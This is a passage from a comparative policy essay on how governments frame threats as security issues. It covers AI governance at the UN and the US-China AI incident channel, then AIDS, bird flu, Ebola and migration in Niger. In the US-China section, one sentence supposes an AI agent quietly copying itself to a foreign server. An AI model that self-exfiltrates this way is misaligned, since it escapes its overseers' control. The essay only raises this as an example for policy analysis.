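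| China | Yes | Partly, with equal weight on development | Human control and shared governance, with few details | The UN |
| Russia | Yes | Left open | Human control, on terms each state sets | Intergovernmental talks by consensus |
| France | Yes | Yes | Common rules with oversight | The UN, including the Security Council |

President Trump's use of the term "super intelligence" is not evidence that he accepts warnings about catastrophic AI risk. In the AI safety literature, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people, and those who use the word are often warning about it. Trump uses the phrase as a new name for AI in general because he dislikes the old one. In the speech in which he rejected a "globalist scheme", he spoke of "super intelligence" and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*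 (2026) reports.

Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" earlier that month and said that AI's only necessary safeguard was a "high IQ" president. At the UN he also objected to the people giving the warnings, complaining that those who used to warn about global warming were now warning that AI would kill everyone.

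His administration nevertheless treats AI as a security matter. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare step against an American company, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the administration can oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American technological primacy as a national-security imperative. This is national securitization in which the feared threat is a rival's success. This view also explains why Kratsios could tell the Council, as the Center on International Cooperation reports, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", since international rules would bind the leader most.

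According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), senior State Department official Jacob Helberg presented the administration's alternative, a Declaration on AI Opportunity, at a meeting of partner countries in June 2026 and urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. Better evidence of extinction risk would not by itself persuade this government, because it also objects to the remedy and the forum. But the American position can change with the government. President Biden's administration brought AI to the Council in December 2024, when the country's place in the AI race was much the same.

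China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, cooperation and equal weight on development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. President Xi Jinping said in Washington the same week that AI must develop under human control. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Xi with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", to argue that the White House stood nearly alone.

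China may prove less cooperative than it looks. Beijing gives up little by supporting UN oversight while Washington refuses it, and neither government backed that month's call for control of frontier models. At home, China has leaned towards risk management. On 14 September its authorities released version 3.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommended technical countermeasures, as Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

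Russia accepts that AI is dangerous and shares much of the goal of controlling it, but rejects any international body that could overrule its own decisions. Its deputy ambassador agreed that reducing AI's risks meant, above all, keeping it under human control, which could be mistaken for support of Bengio. But he also said that states should decide on the controls nationally, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Consensus lets any participant block a decision, and an intergovernmental format leaves companies and independent scientists without a vote.

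France went furthest. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global governance mechanism. France's argument about weapons expertise also gave it a reason to bring the subject specifically to the Council. Yet President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly the day before that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France meant to take part. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and the ability to audit the systems it used. France presumably sees no contradiction between arguing for humanity and promoting its own industry, since a state with its own models has more say over the rules.

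### The same words for different things

A shared vocabulary may hide disagreements like these. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) looks for them in official documents from the European Union, the United States and China dated between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

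They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and linked words that appeared in it together. Common words turn up together by chance, so they scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means neither occurs without the other. Guo and Zhang dropped weakly linked pairs but kept some links for central terms such as "AI" and "safety" if they occurred often enough.

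They then measured each word's place in the resulting network in two ways. Degree centrality rises with the number of other words a word connects to, and they took it to show what a government sees as the problem. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected words, and they took it to show the means by which a government acts.

| | European Union | United States | China |
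|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Machinery | conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | education (0.437), employment and finance (0.401 each) | generated content (0.484), labelling (0.460) |
| Closest to "safety" | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

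On this evidence, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, the United States treats it as a system that should perform reliably in each sector, and China treats it as a service whose output must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three are regulating different things under the same name, which they call "structural incommensurability", and that no technical adjustment will align their rules.

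The differences are plausible, but some may come from the texts' wording. The AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" many times, which would push "health" close to "safety" whatever its drafters thought. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so the apparent fusion of safety and national security partly reflects vocabulary. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American results are a poor guide to the views of the government that spoke in New York in 2026. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy documents may differ from enforcement and that they left out the Global South and middle powers.

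Neither "humanity" nor "extinction" is among the twenty terms closest to "safety" in any of the three collections. When officials write rules, they mostly write about risks to be managed, even in years when their leaders signed declarations about catastrophe.

### The US–China channel

The two leading AI powers did reach one agreement that autumn. Trump and Xi had decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a round in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Around the same time, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were negotiating protocols on AI. Both worried about advanced models reaching non-governmental actors, and neither wanted to stifle innovation, according to the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an AI-generated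 summary of news coverage. The non-proliferation agreements follow the same pattern, with rivals cooperating because they fear third parties.

The Washington summit that September produced the text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The Chinese State Council announced both with "AI" in place of "SI." The White House promised the next exchange by November 2026, and Beijing promised it in November.

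Both governments used the language of risk management. Neither named humanity as the thing to protect, called the other a threat or claimed emergency powers, and they paired "risks" with "benefits", as regulators do with a medicine. Some coverage compared the channel to the nuclear hotline, and the comparison partly fits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 to stop a crisis from escalating, and neither country gave up missiles. Separately, at the 2026 summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

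On the first of the four levels of agreement, the arrangement commits both governments to the view that AI carries risks worth discussing. On the other three, they left open whether those risks are a security matter, chose a remedy that restricts no developer, and limited the forum to the two of them. A government that has told the UN it will accept no global structure can sign this without changing its position. Sears would find it hard to call the arrangement a success, since it does little to reduce the danger itself, but it could prevent one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for an attack.

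Its usefulness will depend on what the two sides call an incident, and neither published version defines the word. Bengio had asked the Security Council that same week for a common definition. If Guo and Zhang are even partly right, an American official might think first of a system that failed in use, while a Chinese official might think first of one that disturbed public order. Both might see no reason to call if an AI agent quietly copied itself to a foreign server without breaking anything.

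## Health: AIDS, bird flu samples and Ebola

Governments debated infectious disease as a security threat long before they debated AI as one. Pathogens, like software, cross borders easily, and a few rich countries have most of the companies and laboratories that can respond. Three episodes since 2000 are old enough to compare what governments said with what they then did.

### AIDS at the Security Council

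Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador to the UN, used his country's turn as president of the Security Council to hold a meeting on AIDS in Africa on 10 January 2000. Vice President Al Gore presided and told members that AIDS would kill about as many people in the first decade of the new century as all the wars of the twentieth century had.

The American case also relied on the claim that AIDS could bring down states, because a high death toll does not by itself make a disease a security threat. Most of the people dying were young adults, including soldiers, police officers, teachers and civil servants. According to this argument, armies would weaken, governments would lose essential staff, militias would easily recruit orphans, and the resulting wars would spread the virus further. A US intelligence estimate published that January forecast that infectious disease would worsen economic decay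 and political instability in the hardest-hit countries. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, had also estimated that soldiers in peacetime caught sexually transmitted infections at two to five times the civilian rate.

On 17 July 2000 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, which the United States had sponsored. According to a United Nations (2000) press release from that day, it was the first Council resolution on a health issue. The Council took modest steps, urging states to consider voluntary HIV testing and counselling for troops before peacekeeping missions and asking the Secretary-General for more training on prevention. In the last paragraph, it expressed "keen interest" in further discussion of access to treatment, which mattered far more to most people with HIV than the testing of peacekeepers did.

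The forecast of state collapse did not hold up well. Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins, who reviewed the evidence for UNAIDS in 2006, found that many of the figures about AIDS and armies were "factoids", repeated until they sounded established. The same year Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae concluded that soldiers did not always have higher infection rates than civilians, and that armies were coping better than the forecasts implied. In Botswana, where UNAIDS estimated that more than a third of adults had HIV, the state remained one of the most stable in Africa. The warning may still have had some basis, because drug treatment began to reach large numbers of Africans a few years after the resolution, and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

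Governments also accepted the claim less fully than the unanimous vote suggests. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa, which had more people with HIV than almost any other country, was publicly questioning whether the virus caused AIDS. His government had not got past the first of the four levels of agreement, whether the danger is real, while the Council was voting on whether it was a security matter. Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton re-examined the case in 2013 and concluded that the securitization of AIDS was only a partial success, with support varying between audiences and over time. Rushton's earlier *Framing AIDS* compared four of the main global statements on the disease and found arguments from development and human rights alongside those from security.

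Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, set out the case for and against the security label in 2006. In its favour, it could attract attention and money that ordinary health ministries could not. Against it, he gave several reasons:

- it could move the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV;
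- it could make help depend on the donor's national interest;
- governments could use it to justify treating soldiers and elites first;
- calling an illness an overwhelming threat could make it harder to reduce the stigma attached to those who have it.

Elbe thought that securitization theory could not settle the dilemma. Spending on AIDS later rose greatly, which gives some support to the argument about money. But when President George W. Bush announced the largest programme, $15 billion over five years, in January 2003, he called it "a work of mercy", so the security label was at most one reason for the programme.

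Developing countries used emergency language themselves when it benefited them. In November 2001 they won a World Trade Organization declaration that AIDS could count as a national emergency, a status that makes it easier to override drug patents. They were willing to treat AIDS as exceptional to get cheaper medicine, but that did not mean accepting that it made their states likely to collapse.

### Indonesia withholds its viruses

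Rich countries accepted the warning that bird flu was a security threat, and Indonesia, a poorer country with many of the cases, had to deal with the consequences. The H5N1 virus rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2005 and 2006, many governments feared that it would mutate and cause a pandemic. A British emergency-planning office compared the threat to terrorism, and Western governments hurried to stockpile antiviral drugs (Elbe 2010, *Haggling over viruses*). Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, tried to buy one of these drugs, Tamiflu, for early patients in 2005. She later wrote that she could not get any because countries with no human cases had bought the supply. Australia and Thailand gave Indonesia some of theirs.

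Indonesia's larger grievance was over vaccines. For about fifty years, countries had freely sent flu samples to a laboratory network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and vaccine companies had used the viruses. From July 2005 Indonesia sent the network specimens from all its human bird flu cases. In late 2006 a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from one of the Indonesian strains. The WHO had promised in guidance from March 2005 that its laboratories would not pass viruses outside the network without the permission of the country that supplied them. According to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), Indonesian officials saw the Australian plan as the last of several breaches. They said foreign scientists had already presented results from Indonesian viruses without asking, and had offered Indonesian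 colleagues co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished.

Indonesia then stopped sending samples, in December 2006 according to Elbe and in January 2007 according to the Indonesian officials. Indonesia was by then the centre of the epidemic, and by April 2008 it had recorded 107 of the world's 240 known deaths (Taipei Times, 2008). Without its samples, scientists could not properly track how the virus was changing or develop vaccines against the strain that was killing the most people.

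Supari demanded more than a supply of vaccine. She argued that a virus found in Indonesia belonged to Indonesia, and that the country therefore had a right to a share of whatever companies made from it. The government based this claim on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that gives states control over the genetic resources on their territory.

Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, finds Indonesia's basic claim plausible but its use of the convention weak. No treaty governed the WHO network, and states had not shared samples out of a sense of legal duty. But the convention protects resources that people have conserved and cultivated, such as medicinal plants, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everybody wanted to eradicate it. WHO's revised health regulations, in force from June 2007, did not settle the dispute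 because they require states to share "public health information", which the United States read as including samples and Indonesia read as excluding them. Fidler thought the legal arguments mattered less than the fact that Indonesia had the viruses and other countries needed them.

Supari had noticed this too. In her memoir she says she was happy to learn that the Indonesian strain was unusually virulent, because it meant "bargaining power!" In February 2007 WHO offered to upgrade a laboratory and supply as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She refused, saying she did not want the country to depend on charity, and held out for new rules that would cover every developing country. This was issue linkage, in which a state makes agreement on one matter depend on concessions on another. Some governments now make a similar demand for shared AI computing power.

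Other developing countries supported Indonesia's demand but not its method of withholding samples. At a WHO board meeting in early 2007, a Thai delegate complained that poor countries were sending viruses to rich ones and that in a pandemic "they survive and we die", CIDRAP's *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* reports. In May 2008 the 112-member Non-Aligned Movement backed Indonesia's position. Yet no other state formally refused to share samples, according to Elbe. China had sent no H5N1 specimens for almost a year before June 2007 but did not defend the delay as a matter of principle, WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* reported.

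### What Indonesia received

Indonesia's direct gains were small. It signed an agreement on vaccines with the American company Baxter in February 2007. The United States and Japan together promised $18 million to six countries, including Indonesia, for vaccine production. In May 2007 WHO's member states passed a resolution asking its director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and propose fairer rules, but the dispute continued.

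Sharing resumed only in part. Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali in September 2007, and in May 2008 it promised to share genetic sequences. One virologist said in CIDRAP's *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* that sequences were not as good as viruses, because nobody could reliably predict from them how a strain would behave. The Taipei Times (2009) reported that in October 2009 a new health minister, Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, was still waiting for a global agreement before resuming sharing. She had been lead author on the officials' paper defending the policy, *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008).

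In May 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which recognised that states have sovereign rights over their biological resources and put the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". A company that receives flu viruses from the WHO network must sign a binding contract. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that vaccine makers typically promise WHO at least a tenth of their output during a pandemic, as a gift or at an affordable price. Some Indonesian viruses were being shared again after that, since WHO's lists of strains for possible vaccines came to include one that Indonesia had collected in 2011.

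Fifteen years later WHO had 17 such contracts with vaccine makers, which would give it about 11 per cent of expected production, according to *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*. There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver or whether their host governments would let the doses leave. The Framework's definition of materials also leaves out genetic sequences, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*, a gap that matters more now that a company can design a vaccine from a sequence without receiving the virus.

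Observers disagreed about why Indonesia acted. Edward Hammond, who was sympathetic to Indonesia, described the WHO network in *Indonesia fights to change WHO rules on flu vaccines* as a free research department for the largest vaccine companies. David Heymann, a senior WHO official, said that Indonesia was endangering its own people and everybody else. Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, summed up Indonesia's policy as "share samples, get paid". Holbrooke, who had taken AIDS to the Security Council, co-wrote a newspaper article in 2008 attacking Indonesia's use of sovereignty.

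Some Indonesian officials interviewed by the researcher Paul Forster in 2008 suggested that Supari, their minister, was distracting voters from other failures, or that standing up to the West was simply popular. She also accused the United States of taking virus samples to develop biological weapons, which made it easier for critics to dismiss her other complaints. Elbe concludes that no single motive explains the decision. Supari refused an offer of vaccine for Indonesia alone, which is hard to explain if she only wanted a better deal for her own country, though a minister seeking popularity might also have refused it.

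Elbe mainly argues that treating bird flu as a security threat helped cause the dispute. Fear of a pandemic set off a race for drugs, and poor countries saw that they would be last to get them. The fear also made Indonesia's viruses valuable enough to bargain with. But it brought in $2.7 billion in pledges and led over 140 countries to write pandemic plans. Elbe warns against generalising from one case, and no country refused to share viruses in the same way during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

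### Whose health security?

By then WHO was using the phrase "global health security" for its work on epidemics. William Aldis, a former WHO official, wrote in 2008 that policymakers in rich countries used it to mean protecting their own populations from outside threats such as pandemics and terrorism. Health workers and officials in developing countries took it to mean something closer to good public health for everyone. Aldis reported that some developing countries feared a hidden national security agenda and had begun to doubt that the disease data they shared was being used for their benefit.

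Indonesia had a specific reason for this suspicion, a US Navy laboratory in Jakarta that studied infectious diseases. Supari wanted it out of the country because she suspected it was a back channel for virus samples. The laboratory later closed. Irwin asks "whose security for whom?" in *Indonesia and Global Health Diplomacy* and warns that security language can make countries protectionist.

Countries that distrusted the phrase did not dispute the science. People in Indonesia were dying of H5N1 while the government withheld the samples, so more evidence of the danger would have strengthened its bargaining position without changing its view of the rules. On the four levels of agreement, Indonesia accepted that the danger was real but objected to the remedy.

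### Ebola and resolution 2177

In 2014 three West African governments themselves asked for Ebola to be treated as a security threat. The virus, which spreads through body fluids, had killed about 2,500 people by the middle of September, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Liberia and Sierra Leone had come out of civil wars about a decade earlier. Liberia's defence minister, Brownie Samukai, told the Security Council on 9 September that the country faced "a serious threat to its national existence". He was describing an existential threat in Wæver's sense. The three presidents had also written to the Secretary-General asking for international help.

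The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177 on 18 September 2014. It determined that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, a much stronger statement than any it had made about AIDS in 2000. About 130 states co-sponsored the text (some later counts give 134), more than for any earlier Council resolution. The next day the General Assembly welcomed the creation of a UN mission to respond to the outbreak, the first UN mission set up for a disease.

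Most of the resolution's requests were to countries that did not have the epidemic. Airlines had cancelled flights and neighbouring states had closed their borders, which made it harder to bring in doctors and supplies. The Council called on governments to lift these restrictions and to send medical staff, field hospitals and transport. For the three affected governments, the security label brought help and put pressure on others to stop isolating them, and nobody asked them to give up control of anything comparable to Indonesia's virus samples.

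Co-sponsoring also did not oblige a government to send help, because the Council did not invoke its powers to compel states. Brazil supported the response but told the meeting that the outbreak was first of all a health emergency and a development problem, rather than a threat to peace. Help was slow to arrive. The United States announced that it would send up to 3,000 troops to the region, and they built eleven treatment units in Liberia. Most of the units opened after the epidemic had peaked, so by April 2015 they had treated only 28 Ebola patients. More than 11,000 people died in the three countries.

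### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The argument that Indonesia began is still going on. After the Covid-19 pandemic, in which rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, WHO's members negotiated the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty they adopted on 20 May 2025. The previous day, 124 countries had voted for it in committee, with 11 abstentions and none against. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part.

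WHO's members could not agree on how to share pathogens and the products made from them, so they left the rules to an annex. The Agreement sets a target for manufacturers to make a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO, half of it free. States cannot begin to ratify the Agreement until they adopt the annex, which has to set out when a company must provide these products and who can enforce that.

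Negotiations began in July 2025 and missed their first deadline. On 22 May 2026, WHO's members extended them by a year. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) describes the rival plans that followed in July, a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO. They differ on where samples and sequences would be kept, the conditions for using them, and when users' obligations would begin.

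In the African plan, pathogens and data would stay with the country or region that collected them. To get access, a manufacturer would have to accept the collector's terms for the data and sign a contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This is close to Supari's 2007 position, with WHO as the intermediary. The blocs also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave WHO to negotiate with each company. More than 80 states had submitted draft contracts by December 2025.

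Americo Zampetti, who negotiates for the EU, warned in September 2026 that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the whole Agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), published by the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, gives a calmer account of that month's session. It reports that positions were converging slowly and that some delegates saw no reason to hurry.

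A more practical criticism is that withholding pathogens no longer gives a country much leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), Love, who runs a group that campaigns for access to medicines, argues that companies can usually get a pathogen or its sequence from somewhere else, and that tracing which sequence went into which product may be impossible. Love proposes that governments instead impose the duty to share when a company applies to sell its product, arguing that this would be easier to enforce and would leave scientists free to exchange data. But companies care most about approval in large, rich markets, so the plan would depend on governments there using their power on behalf of other countries, which poor countries have seen little reason to count on.

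When the November 2026 session opened, Pakistan answered the point about alternative sources on behalf of its region. Its delegate said that a sequence being available somewhere does not mean it comes quickly, lawfully and traceably, and that countries will share with confidence "when they can see what comes back". Indonesia, speaking for another group of states, said that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic, which is almost exactly what Supari had said nineteen years earlier. The session ended on 13 November without a finished annex, and members now aim to complete it for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

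### Who asked, and who benefited

Acceptance was widest for Ebola, where the affected governments asked for the security label and could see how it would help them. It was weaker for AIDS in 2000, when the United States both raised the warning and supplied the text of the resolution, and the Security Council offered voluntary testing for soldiers while African patients went without drugs. In the bird flu dispute, rich countries had accepted the warning and wanted Indonesia's virus samples, but Indonesia could not see what it would get in return.

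The Security Council returned to AIDS in June 2011. The United Nations (2011) reported that Gabon's president chaired the meeting and that the speakers included Nigeria's head of state and South Africa's deputy president. Members unanimously reaffirmed their commitment to address AIDS as a threat to peace and security. The evidence that AIDS would cause states to collapse had weakened since 2000, but millions of Africans were now receiving treatment, much of it through international programmes. South Africa had also changed its president and its policy, so treatment was not the only reason for support for this position.

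The governments that asked for help with Ebola also stood to receive it, so these three episodes cannot separate the effect of asking from the effect of benefiting. Ebola also killed quickly and in front of television cameras, and co-sponsoring the resolution committed governments to nothing. The annex negotiations are a harder test because they involve binding contracts. Nearly every government there accepts that another pandemic is likely, but after sixteen months they still disagree about what a country should receive for sharing a virus.

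## Migration: when states adopt another government's threat

Rich countries were slow to say what they would give Indonesia in return for its bird flu viruses, but European governments offered poorer governments money from the start to police irregular migration (entering or staying in a country without its permission). They paid for this policing even in places where local people earned their living from the travellers. Niger enforced the policy for seven years, then abandoned it within months of a coup.

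### How Europe came to see migration as a threat

In the 1950s and 1960s, France, Germany and the Netherlands wanted foreign workers, and French agencies sometimes recruited them without giving them legal status. Governments ended most of this recruitment in the 1970s. Huysmans (2000), in *The European Union and the Securitization of Migration*, dates talk of migration as a security threat mainly to the 1980s, when politicians increasingly described migrants as a danger to public order.

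European integration contributed to this. Under the Schengen Agreements, governments promised to remove checks at their shared borders. Interior ministries worried that criminals would also move freely, and asked for tighter outer borders and closer police cooperation in return. The Dublin Convention settled which country had to handle an asylum claim, and in 1992 member states put justice and home affairs, including migration, into the treaty that created the European Union. Officials were soon discussing asylum in the same meetings as drug trafficking and terrorism. Huysmans links this to a wider argument about who belonged in Europe, in which politicians presented immigrants as a challenge to national identity and the welfare state.

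In 2002, Didier Bigo asked why the description of migrants as a security threat had survived a decade of scholarly criticism. He argued that it served the people who used it. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services compete for budgets and missions, and some soldiers were looking for a new role after the Cold War. They extended the authority they had earned against spies and terrorists to people who crossed borders. If Bigo is right, better information about migrants would change little. His explanation is hard to test, though, because an agency that sincerely sees a threat will often behave the same way as one that wants a larger budget.

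### After September 11

Boswell (2007), in *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11*, examined press coverage, parliamentary debates and EU documents and found surprisingly little evidence that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had strengthened the security case for migration control. British and German ministers at first promised to remove foreign terrorist suspects, but from late 2001 terrorism almost disappeared from European debates about irregular migration.

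Most of the people Spanish police held after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 were Moroccan, and Morocco was the main source of Spain's irregular migrants. The following year, the new government still offered legal status to several hundred thousand irregular migrants, including many Moroccans.

Linking terrorism to migration failed in Britain for practical reasons. A 2001 law let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. In 2003, a review committee pointed out that nearly half of all terrorism suspects were British, and that deporting the others might only export terrorism.

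Boswell also thinks that governments had reasons not to link migration to terrorism. They wanted foreign students, skilled workers and tourists. Immigration agencies knew they could not control borders as fully as voters demanded, so calling migration a terrorist threat would have exposed them to more blame. An AI ministry could be similarly reluctant to call AI a catastrophic threat, since it would have to answer for any misuse it failed to stop.

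EU ministers discussed letting counter-terrorism investigators search databases of visa applicants and of asylum seekers' fingerprints. Boswell sees this as security agencies borrowing migration tools while migration agencies kept their own goals. Bigo could reply that a state that lets police search asylum seekers' fingerprints is treating them as suspects, whatever its ministers say.

Boswell's finding covers only a few years and one kind of threat. She accepts that governments were already treating migration as a security problem on other grounds. Italy, for example, declared a state of emergency in March 2002 after a ship carrying 928 Iraqi Kurds landed in Sicily. Politicians linked migration to terrorism again after the November 2015 Paris attacks. Some of the attackers had entered Europe through Greece among refugees, and Poland's incoming government cited the attacks as a reason not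 to take in asylum seekers under an EU scheme.

### Niger's smuggling law

Agadez, a city in Niger on the southern edge of the Sahara, has long been a stopping point for West Africans on their way to Libya and Algeria. ECDPM's *Migration policies and development* estimates that only 30 per cent of migrants on the route eventually boarded a boat to Europe. Citizens of most West African countries could enter Niger without a visa, and drivers took them north in escorted convoys.

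Niger made migrant smuggling a crime in 2015, partly for domestic reasons. In October 2013, 92 people, nearly all women and children, died in the desert after their vehicle broke down. Most came from southern Niger and were heading for Algeria. Golovko and Willeme (2024) write in *Niger’s Repeal of the 2015/36 Anti-Smuggling Law* that the public reacted very strongly, and that the authorities then said they had to protect travellers.

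European governments wanted the law for a different reason, their fear of people arriving by sea. Mohamed Bazoum, then Niger's interior minister, later said that "the Europeans requested us to reduce the number of migrants" entering Libya, though EU officials denied applying pressure. According to *Construction of the migration paradigm*, published by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, staff of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime wrote much of the text, and migration had not been a priority for Niger's government until Europe took an interest. The law could address both the European fear and Nigeriens' fear of people dying in the desert.

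The government did little with the law until the middle of 2016. By then European money was on its way. At a summit in Valletta in November 2015, the EU had launched a trust fund for Africa, and Niger received €229.9 million from it, more than any other West African country. Clingendael's *Unfulfilled promises* lists how the fund divided €214.9 million of this:

| Purpose | € million |
|---|---|
| Jobs, farming and training in Agadez and other regions | 91.9 |
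| Justice, police and border management | 86.0 |
| Support for migrants and refugees | 29.0 |
| Projects for the Agadez community alone | 8.0 |

The largest single programme gave the national government budget support for justice, security and borders. It totalled €90 million, including €50 million from Italy, according to Sahel Alliance's *Reinforcing the sovereign functions of the Nigerien State*. An EU civilian mission, EUCAP Sahel Niger, trained the security forces, and its mandate came to include helping them to "control and fight irregular migration", according to Statewatch's *72 million for EU security and immigration mission in Niger*.

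Niger did enforce its measures against migrant smuggling. A European commissioner later counted more than 700 arrests and 400 court cases since 2017, according to Agence Europe's *EU and Niger develop cooperation on fight against migrant smuggling*. The number of migrants passing through Niger fell sharply.

### Who paid for it in Agadez

Migration had directly employed more than 6,565 people in the Agadez region, and more than half of all households reportedly earned something from it. People there drove and housed migrants, and sold them food, water and clothing. In a Clingendael survey, 71 per cent of respondents said the anti-smuggling measures harmed their community.

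Police mostly arrested drivers and guides and left the influential businessmen alone. By 2018, on one estimate, only 15 to 20 active smugglers remained in Agadez, and they were better organised than those they replaced. Banditry increased as people lost their income.

The drivers who carried on took remote routes to avoid patrols. The Mixed Migration Centre's *The criminalization of mobility in Niger* reports that migrant deaths in the Sahara rose sixfold between 2015 and 2017. Better counting may explain part of the increase, but the law, which Niger had passed partly to prevent deaths in the desert, probably led to more of them.

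Local authorities drew up a plan to help former smugglers start other businesses. Its pilot phase funded 281 projects and left 687 eligible ones without money. It also shut out 1,447 people who owned vehicles or migrant hostels. Most successful applicants bought livestock or opened small shops.

Clingendael considers whether officials in Agadez exaggerated the neglect to attract more aid. They had a motive, since other regions were competing for the same funds, and Agadez did receive more development money than residents believed. But the arrests began in mid-2016 and the development projects took another year or two to start, so residents faced losses well before the aid arrived.

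### The repeal

On 26 July 2023 soldiers overthrew Bazoum, who had become president two years earlier. The EU refused to recognise the new government and suspended its aid. On 25 November the junta's leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, signed an order repealing the law and cancelling past convictions under it. The government said the law "did not take into account the interests of Niger and its citizens", according to The EastAfrican's *Niger coup leader repeals law against migrant traffickers* (2023). The junta also expelled the EU mission. DW's *Central Niger celebrates junta's repeal of migration law* (2023) described people in Agadez as "overjoyed".

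European officials predicted more arrivals. The UN's migration agency recorded a rise in movements within Niger, from 97,000 in December 2023 to nearly 130,000 in March 2024, but by July 2024 Golovko and Willeme had found no evidence that more people were reaching Europe.

Some observers saw the junta's repeal of the law as retaliation for the lost aid. The Star's *Niger junta repeals law aimed at slowing migration to Europe* (2023) reported that the junta wanted support at home, including in the northern towns that had lived off migration. Community representatives from Agadez had also asked for the change. Any of these reasons could have led the junta to repeal the law without changing its view of how dangerous smuggling was.

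Niger's experience suggests that a government may act against a threat it does not believe in as long as someone pays it to. Niger set up an agency against trafficking and smuggling in 2010, but enforcement stayed weak until European money arrived. In terms of the four levels of agreement, the government carried out the remedy without accepting that migration to Europe was a threat to Niger. It may have been sincerely concerned about deaths in the desert, but that concern did not require reducing the number of travellers.

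This kind of acceptance tends to end when the payments stop or the regime falls. Niger lost its elected government and its European aid at almost the same time, so nobody can say which loss mattered more. The policy was already under strain before the coup, and officials were revising the law after criticism from lawyers and human rights advocates.

The security view of migration had succeeded in Niger by 2016 under Salter's test, which looks for changes in official discourse, budgets or policy, but those changes didn't show how weak the support was. Similarly, if a developing country passed a frontier AI law that foreign advisers had drafted, and did so in return for access to computing power, the law might work well for years but would be poor evidence of what the country's ministers thought about catastrophic risk. It would be better evidence if the country enforced the law before receiving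 anything in return.

### Senegal and Ghana

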